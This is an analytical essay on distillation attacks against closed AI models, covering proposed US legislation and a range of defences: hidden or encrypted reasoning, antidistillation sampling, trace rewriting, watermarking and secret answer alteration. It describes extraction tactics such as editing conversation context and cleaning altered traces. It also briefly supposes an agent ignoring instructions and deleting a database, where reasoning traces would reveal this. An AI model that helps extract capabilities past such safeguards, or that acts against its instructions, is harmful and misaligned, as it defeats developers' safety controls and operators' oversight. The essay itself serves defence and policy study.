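Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios warned distillation can remove the guardrails that keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". These are different from the safeguards that prevent misuse. He was also concerned that foreign companies could appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost.

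The House bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, a think tank that favours stronger action, explains how the bill would work. The Commerce Department would assess which organisations linked to countries of concern had extracted capabilities from American closed models or had run networks of fraudulent accounts. A committee of several agencies would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods, software or technology. The president could also freeze their assets. The bill would create a public list of attackers and a voluntary system for sharing information.

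In August, four senators from both parties introduced a stricter bill, the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026). It would require the Commerce Department to add offenders to the Entity List within 210 days of enactment. The president would have to freeze their assets unless he certified to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest.

The Senate bill defines a model extraction attack as extracting a closed model's capabilities, without authorisation, to build or improve another model. The collector must also have bypassed access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials could infer the collector's purpose from circumstances such as the volume of requests or how closely their timing matched the development of another model. A company that only buys transcripts fits this definition less clearly, because someone else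 did the extracting.

The bill covers companies based in or controlled from China, Russia and other designated countries, and any foreign person elsewhere who carries out such an attack. Read literally, it could put a British research group on the Entity List for training on an API's outputs in violation of the API's terms. An American company that did the same would risk only legal action by the developer.

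Neither bill seems to have become law by December. On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the House bill. The Senate referred its bill to the banking committee on 5 August. A third, bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on countering distillation. One of its sponsors worries that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

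The administration could use its existing powers without waiting for Congress. As of October, however, it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). In November, the Commerce Department listed seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, including the data-centre company Megaspeed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), it listed them because of a risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users.

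Listing a distiller might not stop American companies from selling it answers, because the Commerce Department does not treat cloud computing or API access to a model as a controlled item. The listing would mainly restrict the developer's supply of chips and other technology and make business partners nervous. CNAS wants the president to declare a national emergency over distillation, which would let him ban the sale of answers to distillers directly. It also wants Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access.

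IAPS also suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. That law provides for sanctions over serious trade-secret theft, so the government would again have to decide what trade secret a model's answers contain.

The US has gone further in restricting the computing power that Chinese companies need to train student models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department licensing rule, in force since 19 November, aims to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

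The same article contains some of the only public evidence that anti-distillation measures have slowed the developer of a student model. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This evidence comes from one anonymous source and concerns a single delay, and it doesn't show whether the account controls or changes to the outputs were responsible. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and says it performs as well as models three to four times its size.

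Sanctions and chip controls put pressure on companies that need foreign technology, customers or banks. They do little against an individual who needs hardly any computing power to fine-tune a small model on a few thousand answers and doesn't care about being blacklisted. Slowing the large companies could still reduce the risk from individuals, because many would start from an open-weight model that a large company had published.

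### Objections to tighter control

These controls mostly burden people who aren't distilling anything. They have to show identity documents, and they may lose an account they depend on because a classifier made a mistake. Some customers pay for services that delete their texts immediately, which protects confidential work but makes collection harder to detect. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires keeping at least some data. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Banning all such institutions would therefore mostly stop harmless work.

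Developers can reduce the burden of vetting by asking for documents only when they have reason to be suspicious, and by letting customers appeal to a person. Restricting a few dangerous subjects also affects fewer people than vetting everyone. These measures leave gaps, but a developer that tried to close them all would lose many legitimate customers to less careful competitors.

Open-weight developers and researchers complain instead that companies would decide what counts as an attack. The Center for Data Innovation objects that the House bill relies heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between companies, change often and forbid much that poses little risk. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article about the bill, reports calls for explicit protection of open-source development and safety research. Without such protection, a foreign academic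 who wanted to measure how much dangerous capability leaks from a model might need permission from the company whose safeguards the study could show to be inadequate.

Supporters can point out that the bills do not ban all distillation. The House bill describes authorised training as "a legitimate research method", and the Senate bill excludes any training that the model's owner permits. These provisions protect researchers who have the owner's permission, but the owner still decides who gets it. Explicitly permitting safety research in the bills would answer the complaint better.

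The proposed public lists raise a related problem, because much of the evidence against an accused company would come from its competitors' private logs. 何 also reports a call for a public summary of the evidence behind each accusation. The Senate bill would prevent the Commerce Department from publishing a company's confidential information without its consent, so some accused companies might be unable to see the evidence against them. Keeping detection methods secret is reasonable, because publishing them would help collectors evade detection. An independent reviewer with access to the logs could check the accusations without making the methods public.

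Tighter control could also concentrate power. A few companies would decide who may use the best models, and their terms would keep start-ups from using the outputs to build competitors. If those companies also shared lists of suspicious customers, a customer banned by mistake at one could be banned by all of them. CNAS proposes that they share only technical signals and leave out legitimate users' personal details. That would protect privacy, but people on the list would still need a way to find out they were listed and challenge it.

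Critics also ask why companies that trained their models on other people's writing should be legally protected from the same treatment. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, notes that questions about who owns the data in AI systems are fraught. The companies can reply that using stolen keys and false identities is wrong whoever owns the data. The safety argument doesn't depend on ownership either, because a student model without safeguards is equally dangerous whether or not the teacher model's developer respected copyright.

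The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This would answer many of the objections because it would spare honest customers and most researchers. But a law against fraud would not cover leakage through answers that the developer of a student model bought openly under its own name.

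## Limiting what outputs can teach

A developer can also reduce leakage by making its answers less useful as training data. This affects everyone who collects the answers, including those who buy them openly or second-hand. It also affects every honest customer, so the developer needs changes that greatly reduce what a student model can learn from the answers while barely reducing their usefulness to human readers.

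### Hiding the reasoning

Withholding the teacher's token probabilities hardly affects customers, but it gives little protection because capable student models gain little from them. Hiding the reasoning trace protects more, and leading developers now typically show customers only a short summary of it. According to Interconnects, Google probably began hiding its Gemini models' reasoning because it feared distillation.

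Anthropic sends Claude's reasoning to API customers in encrypted "thinking blocks". The customer's software can't read a block but returns it with the next message so Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Collectors have recovered hidden reasoning from commercial models, in OpenAI's case without breaking the encryption.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a defence the company introduced in the autumn of 2026. The API now checks that a thinking block comes back with the same tools, messages and standing instructions that produced it. If anything earlier in the conversation differs, the API returns an error. A developer can choose to have the block removed instead, and Claude then answers without that part of its reasoning. Anthropic says changing earlier context is a common technique in large-scale distillation, though it accepts that developers also have legitimate reasons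 to do it.

The check covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse from them.

On several recent models, a thinking block also works only for the account that created it or for a linked account. This makes it harder for a collector to move transcripts to new accounts after a ban. Anthropic restricts the transfer of reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. That matters because Zhipu's researchers, in their search for cyber skills, turned to older models when the newest one resisted.

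### What the new defences achieved

On 12 October, Anthropic wrote that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data because of its new methods. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". These are probably the same result, since a tenfold cut is 90% and a hundredfold cut is 99%.

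Anthropic calls this early evidence, and the company can count only the extraction it recognises. If some collectors have learned to look like ordinary customers, the count would fall even though their collecting continued. The figure also measures how much reasoning leaves the service, not how much a student model learns from what still gets out. A 99% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have left about 1.5 million, which is 300 times as many as each student model in the chemistry study trained on. Those models learned from finished answers, which Anthropic still sells.

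Wrongly blocked requests seem to be a small problem for honest customers on average, but they could annoy the people affected. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the classifiers produce fewer than 0.1% false positives, but that Anthropic can charge for a legitimate request it has blocked without giving the customer a response. If the 0.1% is a share of legitimate requests, a service that handles ten million of them a day could wrongly block up to 10,000.

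Some developers also have to change their software, because programs that shorten a long conversation, insert reminders into it or switch tools halfway through may now trigger errors. Removing the affected thinking blocks avoids the errors but can make Claude produce many more tokens, which the developer pays for. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common of these edits. It presents preserved thinking only as a way to make distillation campaigns "more difficult to execute".

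OpenAI has adopted a similar rule. If someone edits an earlier message, its API drops the reasoning that followed. Classifiers also check some model outputs for leaked reasoning before the customer receives them. In an internal test reported by O’Shei, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

That is a 270-fold improvement against the attacks OpenAI tried. If real collectors succeeded at the same rate, they would still get about 2,000 traces from a million attempts, but a million attempts are much easier to notice than the roughly 3,700 that would have been enough before. A collector could also find an attack that OpenAI's test does not include.

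### What students learn from answers alone

Hiding the reasoning helps only if students learn much less without it, and this seems to depend on the subject. Researchers have compared nine defences using a Qwen3 teacher with 14 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion. The student scored 67.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems after training on the usual data, and 31.4% when the researchers removed the reasoning from that data. Removing the reasoning did not affect the student's programming ability.

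A likely explanation is that a finished program already contains most of the solution, while a mathematical answer without its working contains very little of it. A detailed chemistry answer is more like a program, which fits the gains in the chemistry study. Hiding the reasoning therefore probably protects least where the visible answer is itself a long explanation or procedure.

Even in mathematics, the drop from 67.8% to 31.4% may overstate the protection. A student trained on bare answers can learn to reply without working through the problem, and would then do worse than its knowledge allows. A developer can avoid this by letting the student generate its own reasoning and using the teacher's answers only to check the results. Answers used this way provide much less than worked solutions would, but they are still useful.

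Allouah and colleagues found that student models trained on summaries of reasoning traces still gained some capability, while OpenAI found that students learned more from exact traces in cybersecurity. How much hiding the trace reduces leakage therefore varies with the task, so developers who rely on it would need to measure the reduction for each dangerous capability they care about.

### Antidistillation sampling

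A developer that wants customers to see the full reasoning can use anti-distillation, which changes the text so that a student model trained on it learns less. Savani and colleagues proposed an influential method in 2025 that changes how the teacher model picks each token. Among the tokens to which the teacher assigns a reasonable probability, the method favours those that would most harm a student's training.

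The developer doesn't know which model a collector will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in for the student. It also chooses a test, such as a set of mathematics problems, on which it wants students to do badly. Let $\ell(\theta_P)$ be the stand-in's loss on this test, where $\theta_P$ are its weights and a higher loss means worse performance. If the stand-in takes one small training step of size $\eta$ on a token $x$, its loss on the test changes by about

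$$\Delta(x) \approx \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_P)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(x\mid \text{context};\theta_P)$$

The first gradient is the change in weights that would raise the loss fastest. The second is the change that training on $x$ produces. When the two point in similar directions, the product is positive and training on $x$ makes the stand-in worse.

Calculating the second gradient for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a word, would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They calculate $g=\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$ once and make a copy of the stand-in whose weights have moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that harmful direction. They then compare the probabilities that the two versions give each token:

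$$\widehat{\Delta}(x)=\frac{\log p(x\mid\text{context};\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(x\mid\text{context};\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token pushes a model towards the damaged version. Running each version once gives a harm estimate for every possible next token. The teacher, with weights $\theta_T$, then samples from

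$$p'(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p(x\mid\text{context};\theta_T)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\widehat{\Delta}(x)\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and at $\lambda=0$ the teacher generates text as usual.

In the earlier example, the teacher gives 60% to "therefore", 30% to "so" and 10% to "hence" at a temperature of 1. If the harm term $\lambda\widehat{\Delta}$ is 1 for "so" and 0 for the others, the probability of "so" rises to about 54% and that of "therefore" falls to about 40%. A reader would not notice this change, but such small changes add up over thousands of tokens. A token to which the teacher gives a very low probability stays unlikely unless its harm term is very large.

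Savani and colleagues tested the method on school and competition mathematics. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The stand-in was a Qwen2.5 model and the student a Llama 3.2 model, both with 3 billion parameters. With a strong setting of $\lambda$, the teacher still solved about 70% of the problems, but training on its traces left the student worse than before. When the researchers instead raised the temperature to make the teacher's writing more random, the traces did as much damage only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

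That comparison shows that the method is much better than adding noise, but the teacher's 70% accuracy is still low. The same teacher scored 92.8% on MATH, under different conditions, in the results Epoch AI compiled. A customer would hardly accept losing around 20 percentage points of accuracy to protect the company's model. Lowering $\lambda$ preserves more of the teacher's accuracy but gives it less protection.

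The method worked even though the stand-in and the student came from different companies, which is encouraging. But both were the same size, so the result doesn't show how well a small stand-in would represent a student a hundred times larger. The stand-in also has to use the same tokens as the teacher, because the rule adds their scores token by token. Running two versions of the stand-in alongside the teacher adds compute to every response.

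For safety, the method's most interesting feature may be that developers can choose the test. Savani and colleagues used mathematics but note that the loss can represent almost any capability. A developer could in principle choose a test of dangerous chemistry and leave students free to learn everything else. That might fail if a student's dangerous chemistry can't be damaged without also damaging its ordinary chemistry.

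### Rewriting the trace after the answer

Antidistillation sampling can lower the teacher's accuracy because each altered token becomes part of the reasoning from which the teacher continues. Trace rewriting avoids this by letting the teacher finish first. Ma and colleagues describe a response as a series of reasoning steps followed by a final answer:

$$r=(s_1,s_2,\dots,s_k,a)$$

The developer keeps the answer $a$ and replaces the steps $s_1,\dots,s_k$ with a version that should still make sense to a reader but teach a student less. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. One instructs a language model to rewrite the trace, and others use gradients to search for changes that harm the student's learning. The instruction worked well and did not make the customer's final answers worse. The largest drop in student accuracy was 61.3%, and other students lost less.

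*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a gentler approach called PART, which tries to keep everything a human reader would want. PART removes the teacher's self-talk from a reasoning trace and puts intermediate conclusions before the steps that support them. People can still follow the argument, but the changes disturb a student model's training more because it learns token by token. A small extra model does the rewriting, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the teacher.

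The protection was correspondingly modest. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 54.17% on the 2024 AIME competition when trained on ordinary traces and 46.88% when trained on rewritten ones, a drop of about 7 percentage points, or 13.5% of its score. A company worried about a commercial rival might find that drop useful, but the student still has most of the ability the developer wanted to protect.

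Several methods from 2026 try to increase protection without obviously damaging the text. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) lets the teacher answer first, then makes the presentation of its reasoning more complicated so that a student learns the clutter and misses the underlying pattern. The paper criticises earlier methods for making students worse only by making the teacher's answers noticeably less accurate or its language less natural.

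*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) returns to changing the token scores as the teacher writes, but explicitly aims to keep the reasoning fluent. Its tests of antidistillation sampling found traces that switched into another language midway through an English problem. The final answer could still be right, so a test that graded only answers would have missed the damage. The paper calls this "anti-distillation hacking". Muddled reasoning makes even a correct answer less useful to someone who reads the reasoning to check the result.

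Hartman and colleagues focus on whether a collector would notice that traces had been altered. Their method, TARS, can be modelled as cutting several short stretches out of a trace, and they derive limits on how easily someone could detect the cuts. Students trained on the altered traces did worse than those trained on the originals. Hartman and colleagues also show faulty traces from antidistillation sampling and DOGe, another method from 2025, as examples of damage that reveals a defence.

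### How well altered outputs hold up

The comparison of nine defences gives much less encouraging results than the papers that introduced these methods. Paraphrasing the teacher's outputs barely affected the student. Poisoning the training data mainly made the student's conversation less fluent and left its skills at particular tasks intact. Only removing the teacher's reasoning made a large difference, and only in mathematics. Plain paraphrasing may have done so much worse than Ma and colleagues' rewriting because it is not designed to mislead a student. But the simulated collector made no effort to overcome the defences, so a real one might have done even better against them.

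The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. A collector can discard traces that look wrong, or have another model rewrite them in a plainer style. Filtering wastes some of the data, but a company with millions of exchanges can spare it. Rewriting costs money and may remove useful information along with the damage.

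A defence that greatly lowers a teacher's accuracy is hard to hide. If a teacher normally answers 90% of some questions correctly, a collector who tries 50 of them expects about 45 correct answers, with chance variation of about two either way. A defence that lowers accuracy to 70% produces about 35, which is far outside that range. Methods that leave the final answer unchanged avoid this check. The collector then has to judge the reasoning itself, which is harder, particularly if the altered trace is fluent.

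The collector has an advantage because the developer must choose a defence before selling an answer, while the collector can look at the answer before deciding how to clean it or train on it. *The Distillation Game*, by Allouah and colleagues, calls for adaptive evaluations, in which the student's side responds to the defence. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) cites a similar result from jailbreak research, where stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences.

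It also takes some thought to say when a defence has failed. Suppose a student scores 40 before training, 70 after training on normal traces and 50 after training on altered ones. The share of the gain that the defence blocks is

$$1-\frac{50-40}{70-40}\approx 67\%$$

Suppose a collector cleans the altered traces and its student scores 65. The defence then blocks only about 17% of the gain. That is a failure if the goal is to prevent distillation entirely, but the developer might still think the defence worthwhile if cleaning the data made distillation five times as expensive.

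By the same measure, the developer gains little extra benefit if a student model ends up worse than it started. Collectors test their models before releasing them and can discard a damaged one. They lose the money and time they spent on it, which may matter a good deal to a small group, but they still have the original open-weight model and are no less capable than before.

The more basic limitation is that most of these methods alter reasoning, while dangerous knowledge can also be in the final answer. An answer to a chemistry question can be several pages of explanation. A developer can't make those pages less instructive to a student model without risking making them less useful to the customer, who is paying for the explanation. Anti-distillation works best when the student model learns from a part of the output that the customer doesn't need.

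### Tracing a student to its teacher

A developer that can't stop a student from learning from its teacher's outputs may still be able to show which model the student learned from. One way is to watermark the teacher's outputs with a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In the well-known design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule uses the preceding text to choose which tokens in the vocabulary are "green", and the teacher slightly favours those tokens.

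Anyone who knows the rule can count them. If a text has $N$ tokens, $G$ of them are green, and a share $\gamma$ would be green by chance, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The $z$-score measures how many standard deviations the count of green tokens is from what chance would produce. With half the vocabulary green, 1,000 tokens of ordinary text contain about 500 green ones. A count of 550 gives a $z$ of about 3.2, which would happen by chance in less than one in a thousand texts. The same 55% share in 10,000 tokens gives a $z$ of 10, which essentially rules out chance. Repeated phrases make the real calculation more complicated, but the principle is the same.

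A student trained on watermarked text can pick up the preference for green tokens. This preference can be faint because the student also learns from other data, but anyone with access to the student can generate enough text to make it clear. Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that they could detect such training with high confidence when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, provided they had the student's weights. Most of the Chinese models in the current dispute are open-weight, so testers would often have the weights they need.

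Ma and colleagues designed their rewriting to add watermarks as well as to weaken training. In their experiments, they could detect the watermark in student models reliably and with almost no false alarms, which is useful if governments use the result to decide whom to sanction. However, as with other alterations, the collector could weaken the watermark by rewriting the text before training on it.

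A positive result shows that the teacher's text reached the student, but not how it got there. People post Claude's answers on websites and in public code, and a developer that trains on a large part of the web will collect some of them unintentionally. A strong mark would suggest more than accidental collection, though the company could have bought the text from a reseller without ever opening an account. The teacher's developer could give each suspected account its own mark, which would connect a student to particular purchases, but if the campaign used thousands of accounts, each mark would be harder to find.

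Without a watermark, investigators have to compare the models' behaviour, for example by checking whether a suspected student writes or reasons more like the teacher than other models do. The August paper on reasoning traces did something like this with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The choice of comparison models matters a great deal, because two models can resemble each other if both learned from a third, or if both were trained on web pages full of AI-written text, as is now common everywhere.

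These tests could improve the evidence in a dispute that relies mostly on private logs. An independent laboratory could test a published model for a watermark without seeing any customer's conversations, but it would need to know the watermark's rule and keep it secret. Publishing the rule would let outsiders confirm the result, but it would also help collectors remove the mark from later data.

Tracing does not take the capability back, because the student model already has it by the time anyone can test the model. The threat of being caught might deter a company that wants American customers. It would matter less to a company that already expects sanctions, and hardly at all to someone who trains a model privately to misuse it.

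### Altering answers in secret

The NSA, CISA and FBI want developers to go further against suspected distillers than most of the research proposes. The second recommendation in their advisory is to "subtly alter responses" so that collecting them is less useful. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, notes that the provider would not tell the user about the changes. The advisory's opening summary refers to "suspected" attempts, but Hsiao and CyberInsider both report that the advice applies when the provider has high confidence.

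A practical argument for secrecy is that a collector that doesn't know its data is slightly worse may keep paying for it and spend weeks training on it. If it discovers the problem late, it also has to wonder which of its older data it can trust. A collector whose account is banned knows at once and moves to another, as Alibaba did.

But the developer will sometimes suspect the wrong people. In the earlier example of a service with a million accounts, two independent tests together flagged about 900 distillers' accounts and 100 innocent ones. Even at that fairly high level of confidence, secret alteration would give 100 honest customers worse answers. A customer who loses an account can complain and get it back, but one who receives subtly wrong code may blame their own mistake, or not notice until the program fails. The harm could be serious if the code runs medical equipment or the answer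 concerns a drug.

The suspected account may also serve many people, such as a proxy service's ordinary customers or the Kimi users whose questions Moonshot forwarded, and they would receive the altered answers too. Some errors could then enter an open-weight student model and reach its users, who had no part in collecting the data.

Secret alteration also seems more likely to fool honest users than distillers. A company that runs quality checks on millions of responses has a good chance of noticing a change, while an ordinary customer asks a question once and has no reason to compare the answer with another account's. The developer can make the alteration smaller to escape the distiller's checks, but then it gives less protection.

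Giving a shorter explanation or leaving out reasoning is less dishonest than inserting a false statement, because what remains is still true. CyberInsider lists reduced reasoning among the changes that the agencies suggest. A company could state in its terms that it may give less detailed answers to accounts it suspects of distillation. The company would lose some of the element of surprise, but customers would know that this could happen and could ask for a review.

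Preserved thinking shows that a defence can be more open than this. When the API finds that a conversation has changed, it returns an error or lists the thinking blocks it has removed. An honest developer can then find and fix the problem, while a distiller learns only that the attempt failed. Anthropic does drop reasoning from an unlinked account without an error message, but it has published that rule and doesn't put anything false into the answer. For a safety measure that will affect some innocent people, this seems much easier to defend than secretly giving them bad answers.

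### Hidden reasoning and outside scrutiny

Withholding reasoning from distillers also withholds it from customers. O’Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an autonomous agent is doing. A trace often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, even though it is not a fully reliable account of how the model reached its decision. Someone who can read the trace may be able to stop the agent before it deletes a database, rather than finding out afterwards from its actions.

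A summary preserves some of that warning, but it may leave out the one odd sentence that would have alarmed a careful reader, since a summariser keeps what seems central to the task. Developers can monitor the full reasoning themselves, with more computing power than most customers have. This monitoring protects customers only if the developer looks for the problems that matter to those customers, and outsiders can't check how well it does so.

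Hiding a model's reasoning traces protects the public from unsafe student models, but it also protects the developer from competitors and from embarrassment when the reasoning looks bad. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive determined how much the developer hid. The safety reason may still be valid, but this uncertainty is a reason to want someone outside the company to see the traces.

Altered traces are more misleading than hidden ones. Customers know when a trace is missing, but they may take a rewritten one for a record of what the model was thinking, when another model has reordered it, cluttered it or cut parts out. A researcher who used such traces to learn whether a model reasons honestly would partly be studying the defence. PART is designed to keep the information in a trace, but it removes the self-talk, where a model may express doubt or notice that it is being tested. A developer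 that sells altered traces should therefore tell customers that they have been altered.

Access to traces could depend on the user. Independent evaluators and safety researchers could read complete, unaltered traces under the kind of vetting that developers already use for sensitive biology, while ordinary customers receive summaries. Companies that run agents in risky settings could keep their own agents' full traces in a secure system and open them after an incident. Each arrangement adds another place where traces could leak, but a few hundred evaluators reading samples would expose far less than selling every trace to anyone with an account.

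## What a safety case would have to show about leakage

A developer can slow collectors down and make its outputs less useful to them, but a safety case also has to establish how much capability still leaks. Anthropic has published enough about its policies and tests to show how much of this a developer can currently establish.

### What Anthropic's documents cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, mentions distillation only in its record of past changes. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation attacks, explaining that they had not reached potentially harmful thresholds but that distillation "remains a concern for more capable models". Anthropic now sells more capable models under stronger protections,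 but the policy still has no rule on distilling them.

For known chemical and biological weapons, the policy recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong case that neither "usage of product surfaces" nor stolen weights would do much to raise the chance of a catastrophe caused by one person or a small team. A student model doesn't fit either route well, because nobody has stolen the teacher's weights and the person misusing the student may never have used the teacher's service. A developer could stretch "usage" to include buying answers for training, but the case would then need evidence about student models, which the policy doesn't request. The policy's introduction says that what matters to society is the risk to the whole ecosystem, which is a good reason to include student models in the case.

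Anthropic gives distillation more attention in its Risk Reports, which the policy requires every three to six months. The August 2026 report discusses it in a section on how the company's work speeds up AI development elsewhere. thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the report's definition of a distillation attack as the unauthorised, systematic extraction of transcripts to train another model, by someone who gets round controls such as regional restrictions. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, a successful attack must collect roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produce a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology.

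The chemistry study described earlier would not count as a successful attack under this test. Its student models trained on 5,000 exchanges, half the required number, and they improved in a subject that is not on the list. A customer who bought the same answers openly might not have bypassed any control either. The definition suits a company worried about industrial rivals, but a safety case about weapons needs one that also covers small collections and openly purchased ones.

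### A claim that evidence could test

Feakins and colleagues note that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. In such a case, the argument about leakage would be a branch, a group of smaller claims that together support one part of the conclusion. It might read:

1. The capability of concern is $C$, measured in a model that does not refuse.
2. Students need at least $N$ permitted exchanges with the teacher to reach $C$.
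3. Nobody can collect more than $U$ suitable exchanges before the developer stops them, and $U$ is well below $N$.
4. If claim 2 or 3 fails, students could have reached $C$ about as soon by training on other available material.
5. These claims hold until a stated date, or until one of several listed events.

The developer can take $C$ from thresholds it already uses. For instance, one threshold in Anthropic's policy is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Hacking needs its own threshold. Anthropic measures hacking when it tests distillation, but hacking isn't one of the four threats rated in the August report.

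Claims 2 and 3 amount to an inequality with a safety margin $k$:

$$U \le \frac{N}{k}$$

Suppose a student needs at least 40,000 exchanges to reach $C$ in the developer's tests. With a margin of four, the claim holds only if no collector can get more than 10,000. The margin allows for better students and training methods than the developer tried. $U$ also has to include transcripts that collectors share or sell to one another, since a student can learn from all of them together.

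If no student reaches $C$ with any amount tested, the developer can make a claim only about amounts up to the largest it tried. If a student needs only a few hundred exchanges to reach $C$, no practical limit on accounts would be low enough, and the developer would have to restrict the answers themselves. On some of the chemistry tasks, students made nearly all their gains within the first 500 examples, although nobody showed that those gains reached a dangerous threshold.

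### Training students on the developer's own outputs

The most direct evidence for $N$ would come from a developer that trains students on its own permitted outputs and tests what they can do. rud.is reports that Anthropic has already done a version of this, fine-tuning base models on transcripts from its production service to measure two defences. One replaces Claude's reasoning with a summary. The other replaces the longer notes an agent writes between tool uses with short paraphrases written by a smaller Claude model.

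With the defences on, students gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. One possible reason is that much of the useful biology is in the final answers, which the defences leave alone. If so, summarising more of the reasoning won't help. Another possible reason is that production transcripts contain too little biology for a small difference to show up, in which case the test needs better data.

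To make a safety case, the developer would need to test outputs that a determined collector would choose. A random sample of traffic could understate leakage of a particular capability, because most customers ask about other things. The developer should train several student models from different families, including the strongest open-weight model available, and increase the amount of data in steps to see where the gains level off. It should also train some students further with reinforcement learning, because distillation may only have to make a student good enough for that training to work.

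The comparison model matters as much as the student. For each amount of data $n$, the developer could train one copy of the student on its own model's answers and another on answers from the best open-weight teacher. The contribution of the closed deployment is then

$$A(n)=F_{\text{closed}}(n)-F_{\text{open}}(n)$$

where $F$ is the student's score after training. Suppose the student scores 30 before training, 45 after learning from the open-weight teacher and 50 after learning from the closed one. It gained 20 points from the closed model's answers, but only 5 of them depended on the closed deployment. Kaunismaa and colleagues did not measure this quantity.

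A test in which the student fails also needs enough attempts. If a student fails a dangerous task 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

$$1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03$$

A student with a 3% success rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts, and one success might be enough for it to start improving through practice. A thousand attempts without a success would lower the upper limit on the success rate to about 0.3%. To test for weapons capabilities, the developer would need substitute tasks that are safe to run, and the quality of those substitutes would limit the claim regardless of the number of attempts.

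These tests create the kind of model the safety case is about, so the developer would have to guard the students' weights closely and delete them afterwards. An outside evaluator should check the results, because the developer chooses the students and tasks and also wants to sell the teacher. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers to see a nearly unredacted report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request such a review, but according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report.

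### How much someone can collect unnoticed

The developer can estimate $U$ by asking staff or contractors to pose as collectors and recording how much they get before anyone stops them. If monitoring catches all 20 of 20 attempts, the true share that escapes could still be as high as 14%. Some attempts should be slow, because slow collection leaves fewer exchanges in the period that monitoring covers. rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect misuse spread over many requests. Someone who collected 5,000 exchanges evenly over a year would collect only about 410 in any 30-day period.

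The testers would also need to keep adapting their methods, because real collectors do. Anthropic describes one company that sent more than 12,000 trial requests to find ways of extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. A low average success rate therefore gives little assurance if collectors can find the methods that work and repeat them.

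An incident in the August report shows that monitoring can fail for reasons largely unrelated to the skill of the people collecting model outputs. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters did not block anything in traffic from the outside workers who give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, but a search for dangerous questions would not identify harmless biology answers that someone had saved for training.

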